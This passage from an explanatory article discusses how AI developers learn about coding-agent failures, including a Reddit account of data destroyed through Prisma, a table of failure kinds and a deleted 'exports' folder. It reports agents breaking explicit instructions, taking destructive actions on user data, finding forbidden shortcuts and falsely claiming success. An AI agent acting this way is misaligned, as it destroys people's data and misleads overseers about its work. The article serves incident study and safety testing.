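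Some critics, including the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, doubt that correcting one failure after another can work. Responding to OpenAI's account of its long-running model, he warned that a company that keeps patching the latest issue is "sitting on a time bomb". This is a serious concern for training, because a model that has learned to avoid one forbidden shortcut may find another. It applies much less to a barrier such as Railway's delay, which doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

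The Reddit post also supports the optimists, because one good public account of a failure with a common tool can replace many private reports. Prisma is available to anyone, and the post gives enough detail to build a test with a live database, an outdated folder and a request to compare structures. Any model developer could run its agents through that situation thousands of times.

### Which failures still need a report

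How much a developer can learn on its own therefore depends on the kind of failure:

| Kind of failure | What the developer can learn without a report |
|---|---|
| The agent often breaks explicit instructions | Nearly everything, since the failure repeats and the transcript shows it |
| The agent falsely claims success on a task whose outcome software can check | A great deal, from tests with known answers |
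| The agent destroys data through a widely used tool | Enough for a test, once one detailed account is public |
| A new model behaves badly in a way that nobody expected | Often something, if the company monitors its own use closely |
| The mistake depends on one customer's old system or unusual permissions | Very little, unless the developer happens to have a similar system |
| The agent's action looks correct in the transcript | Perhaps a careless habit, but not the harm |

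The deletion of "exports" belongs in the last row. Anthropic could train the model to look inside a folder before deleting it, and that check might well have saved the reports. But its staff would have little reason to do that work before fixing other faults, because they had never heard of the loss.

Developers would learn far more from one company's report explaining what an agent erased from its old file server, and why the command was dangerous there, than from another hundred complaints that an agent ignored a formatting rule. But that company may be among the least likely to send a report if it has regulated customers, zero data retention and a lawyer who would prefer that it not discuss the failure.
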